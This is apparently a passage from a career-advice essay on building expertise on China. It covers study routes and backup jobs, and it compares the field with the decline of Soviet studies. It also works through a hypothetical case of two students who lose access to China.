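A student who took 15 hours of classes a week for 40 weeks in Taiwan would get 600 hours of Chinese, just over a quarter of an American diplomat's course. Taiwan's education ministry offers Huayu Enrichment Scholarships, which pay a monthly stipend to foreigners learning Mandarin. USCET found that some American universities had moved their mainland programmes to Taiwan. A year there doesn't depend on a mainland visa, but an employer with no use for Chinese will see little value in it. Doing a part-time research project alongside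 the classes can make the year more valuable to such an employer.

In its 2018 guide, 80,000 Hours suggests starting with a job in a government agency, a politician's office or technology journalism at home, then taking on more China issues over time. Someone who loses interest in China can move to another issue without leaving the profession. The main disadvantage is that a busy office leaves little time for learning Chinese.

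Start-ups in China hire people without technical degrees for product management, marketing and operations. 80,000 Hours also mentions the local offices of Western consultancies and banks, but warns that these jobs are precarious and that salaries are generally lower than in the West, except in Hong Kong. A product manager in Shenzhen can apply for the same job in London, but two years of managing relations with Guangdong officials is useful experience in few other places. Teaching English pays $15,000–30,000 a year plus accommodation, sometimes for only four hours' work a day. It can pay for language study but builds fewer useful skills.

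### What Schwarzman alumni did next

Xue Lan, the dean of Schwarzman College, said that 5–10% of international scholars stay in China for work or further study, according to Times Higher Education's *Have Schwarzman scholarships helped change views on China?* (2026). The programme has more than 1,300 graduates, about 80% of them international, so roughly 50 to 100 people stayed. The figure is the programme's own and leaves out graduates who work on China from elsewhere, but it implies that at least nine in ten international scholars need a career outside China.

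Schwarzman Scholars' own profiles show how varied those careers are. Taylah Bland works on Chinese climate policy at the Asia Society, Ella Cheng manages digital-currency products at Coinbase, and Sietse Goffard works for a legal aid group in San Francisco. Elsa Alvarado got a communications post at the Pentagon in 2021, a year after graduating, so a year at Tsinghua doesn't rule out every defence job. Tully also gives the example of Sophia Lugo, who had planned to become a doctor, interned at the Chinese genetics company BGI and now runs a biotechnology company.

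The programme chose most of these examples, and it had admitted the students for their promise, so many would probably have done well without it. A fairer test would compare the 150 people in each class with the 250 or so who were interviewed but not admitted. Even then, it would be early to judge, because the oldest graduates are only in their mid-thirties.

### Does China expertise have good fallbacks?

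Few backup jobs require China expertise, although 80,000 Hours says there are "lots of backup options" for people who work on coordination with China over AI, because they can use the same knowledge on other problems. Schneider estimated in 2022 that, outside think tanks, universities and government, about 100 Americans had China-focused jobs at political risk firms, in corporate government relations and at industry groups. If they stay five years on average, about 20 such jobs open each year, and some of those are already among his 25 junior openings. Many more jobs benefit from knowledge of China, but applicants for those compete mainly on their other skills.

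The backup options can also fail together. A crisis that ends research visas might also close a consultancy's Beijing office. But governments may want more analysts when relations get worse, which would help people who can get a security clearance.

Some of what a China specialist learns is useful almost anywhere. Someone who can find an original Chinese document, check what it says and explain it in a page can do the same for American or European rules. Expertise in a technical field also keeps its value, and policy contacts at home remain useful because they too change jobs and subjects. Spoken Chinese lasts for years with practice but is useful only in some jobs.

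Knowledge of particular officials stops being useful when they retire or their ministry loses its role. Access is even less secure because someone else can withdraw it, as China did when it sanctioned MERICS.

| Exit | What carries over | What the person may still need |
|---|---|---|
| General AI or biosecurity policy | Policy writing, knowledge of regulation, contacts | Technical knowledge of AI or biology |
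| Journalism | Chinese, sources, clear writing | Published articles and often an internship |
| Trade compliance | Ability to trace Chinese companies and their owners | Knowledge of export controls and sanctions |
| Business analysis | Knowledge of Chinese industries | Accounting and statistics |
| Law | Close reading of regulations | A law degree, usually three years in the US |

General AI or biosecurity policy is the best backup option for someone who still wants to reduce catastrophic risks. Another option is trade compliance, which means checking whether a company may legally sell a product to a particular customer. It is a useful hedge because governments add restrictions as relations with China worsen, so demand for this work may well grow. But compliance and business analysis mostly protect a person's income rather than their ability to reduce catastrophic risks.

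Reporters also need visas to work in China. 80,000 Hours expects a new graduate to intern for about six months before finding a full-time job. It recommends English-language publications such as the *South China Morning Post* and advises against Chinese state media, where the work is mostly polishing translations. Law takes the longest to enter. Schwarzman Scholars' *Scholar Industry Showcase* (2022) profiles Atticus DeProspo, who studied criminology at Cambridge after his year in Beijing and then took a law degree at the University of Alabama.

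### What happened to Soviet specialists

American experts on the Soviet Union are the closest historical comparison, because the country they studied suddenly ceased to exist. In March 1946 the US government employed about two dozen of them. Two years later the CIA had 38 Soviet analysts, only 12 of whom spoke any Russian, according to Humanities' *The Cold War's Organization Man* (2009).

In the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, the historian David Engerman traces Soviet studies to the Second World War. Geroid Robinson ran the Soviet division of a wartime intelligence agency's research branch before becoming the first director of Columbia University's Russian Institute. Government money then helped turn a neglected subject into a large academic field. But Engerman told Inside Higher Ed that the field's decline began well before the Soviet Union fell. The political scientist Robert Legvold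 remembers money, students and research being scarce in the 1970s and much of the 1980s.

The number of Russian degrees in the United States fits that account. American universities awarded 715 in 1971, 593 in 1991 and 340 in 2011, according to The National Interest's *The Slow Death of Russian and Eurasian Studies* (2014). The number fell 17% in the 20 years before the Soviet collapse and 43% in the 20 years after.

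PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars of the region, drew on interviews with 26 people connected to Columbia's institute, by then called the Harriman Institute, to describe what followed. Some experts panicked about what they would study for the rest of their careers. By the mid-1990s, Columbia had stopped replacing Russia scholars who retired or left, and the Ford Foundation had pulled back from its long-standing support.

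Other Soviet specialists found new work after the Soviet Union collapsed. Alexander Motyl, who studied its non-Russian peoples, celebrated the collapse with champagne because his neglected subject now covered several new states. An association for the study of nationalities doubled its membership between 1994 and 1997. Rachel Denber worked on human rights, and Peter Charow left academia for business and became BP's vice president for Russia. In *Decline in US Expertise on Russia*, from ASEEES, the main American association for Slavic studies, Stephen Hanson recalls that he and his colleagues became "early specialists in globalization".

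These stories come mostly from people who stayed connected to a leading institute, so they probably leave out many who found nothing. They also suggest that a country's demand for advice may not create demand for experts on that country. In the 1990s, Russia wanted a lot of Western advice on privatisation, constitutions and financial markets, but most of the advisers weren't specialists on the region. An economist who knew little about Russia could get work that a Russia expert without economics could not.

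Some funding for the field continued after 1991. The MacArthur Foundation gave $179 million for work in and on Russia between 1991 and 2011, then halved its grants. The State Department's Title VIII programme spent less than $5 million a year on advanced research about the region. According to PONARS Eurasia's *Why Washington must try harder to understand the Kremlin*, a one-word change in 2012, from "shall" to "may", made that funding optional, and the department stopped it the following year. Students who had relied on it when choosing their careers could not have known that it would end.

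Academic jobs were scarce by then. Only one in four people who had earned doctorates in Slavic studies since 2010 had a tenure-line post, compared with 62% of those who earned theirs in the 2000s, according to an extract in History News Network from Gerber's *The State of Russian Studies in the United States* (2015). Some of the gap is because the newer graduates had had less time to find posts.

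The Soviet comparison fails in several ways. China is very unlikely to disappear as a country, so its specialists are more likely to lose access or funding than to lose their whole subject. The Chinese economy is also far more connected to the rest of the world than the Soviet one was, which creates more private demand for people who understand it. The business and human rights jobs of the 1990s appeared because Russia opened up, so if China closed, such jobs would disappear just as researchers needed them.

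Russia since 2014 better illustrates how researchers can lose access to a country. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes how Russia's annexation of Crimea, its suppression of academic freedom and the pandemic made research there harder, and how the 2022 invasion of Ukraine turned those setbacks into a crisis. Teaching held up better. In Post Alley's *Casualties of War* (2023), the sociologist Theodore Gerber says enrolment remained fairly strong during the pandemic thanks to online classes, although American academics could hardly travel to Russia.

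### Two students lose access to China

Most American students already lost access to China once, during the pandemic. Even in the Schwarzman programme, 30% of the class of 2022 had to study from outside China, one of its graduates told Times Higher Education.

Sam and Ruth are hypothetical 22-year-old Americans who both want to work on Chinese biosecurity. In September 2027, they each start a two-year master's degree, Sam in China studies and Ruth in microbiology with some Chinese classes. Sam then moves to Beijing to study Chinese and interview biosafety researchers, while Ruth joins an American biosecurity organisation, where she spends two days a week on China.

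On 1 March 2030, after a clash near Taiwan, China stops issuing study and research visas to Americans, and the US government advises its citizens to leave.

| | Sam | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese class hours so far | 1,200 | 300 |
| Lost immediately | His course, his interviews and most of his daily practice | A research trip and contact with one laboratory |
| Still has | Good Chinese and half a study | A salary, a technical field and colleagues |
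| Next six months | Finishes the study from published documents while applying for jobs | Moves her two China days to American rules on DNA orders |

Sam's options are all slow. He could take a badly paid internship, continue studying Chinese in Taipei, or start a one-year biosecurity master's degree in September 2030. If he chose the degree, he would enter the profession two years after Ruth.

Yet the same crisis makes Sam's knowledge more useful. Ruth's employer may now need to know whether Chinese laboratories are changing their safety rules, and nobody there can visit to find out. Ruth can read the rules with an AI model's help, but Sam is better at spotting what they omit and knows some of the people who wrote them. Sam could be the best candidate if a donor pays for a post, but otherwise he has no income from his knowledge.

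Suppose China reopens in 2033. Ruth has almost four years' experience in biosecurity but has forgotten much of her Chinese. If Sam has managed to stay in the field, he is one of the few Americans his age who can quickly resume work in China. Sam's route therefore depends on whether he can afford to wait, which is easier with savings.

The better route also depends on the chance of losing access. In the first row of this invented example, Sam does 10 units of good a year with access and 2 without it, while Ruth does 7 with access and 5 without it.

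| Sam's value with access | Sam's value without | Ruth's value with access | Ruth's value without | Sam's route is better if the chance of losing access is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 25% |

Specialising completely in China work can be the right choice for someone who would be much better at it than at anything else. If they would be only slightly better at it, even a moderate risk of losing access makes it better to pair China expertise with another skill.

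Sam could have improved his position without giving up his degree. He could have written his thesis on how China and the United States screen DNA orders, taken one biology course each term, and spent the summer of 2028 at an American biosecurity organisation. He would have arrived in Beijing with slightly weaker Chinese, but in March 2030 he could have called a former employer.
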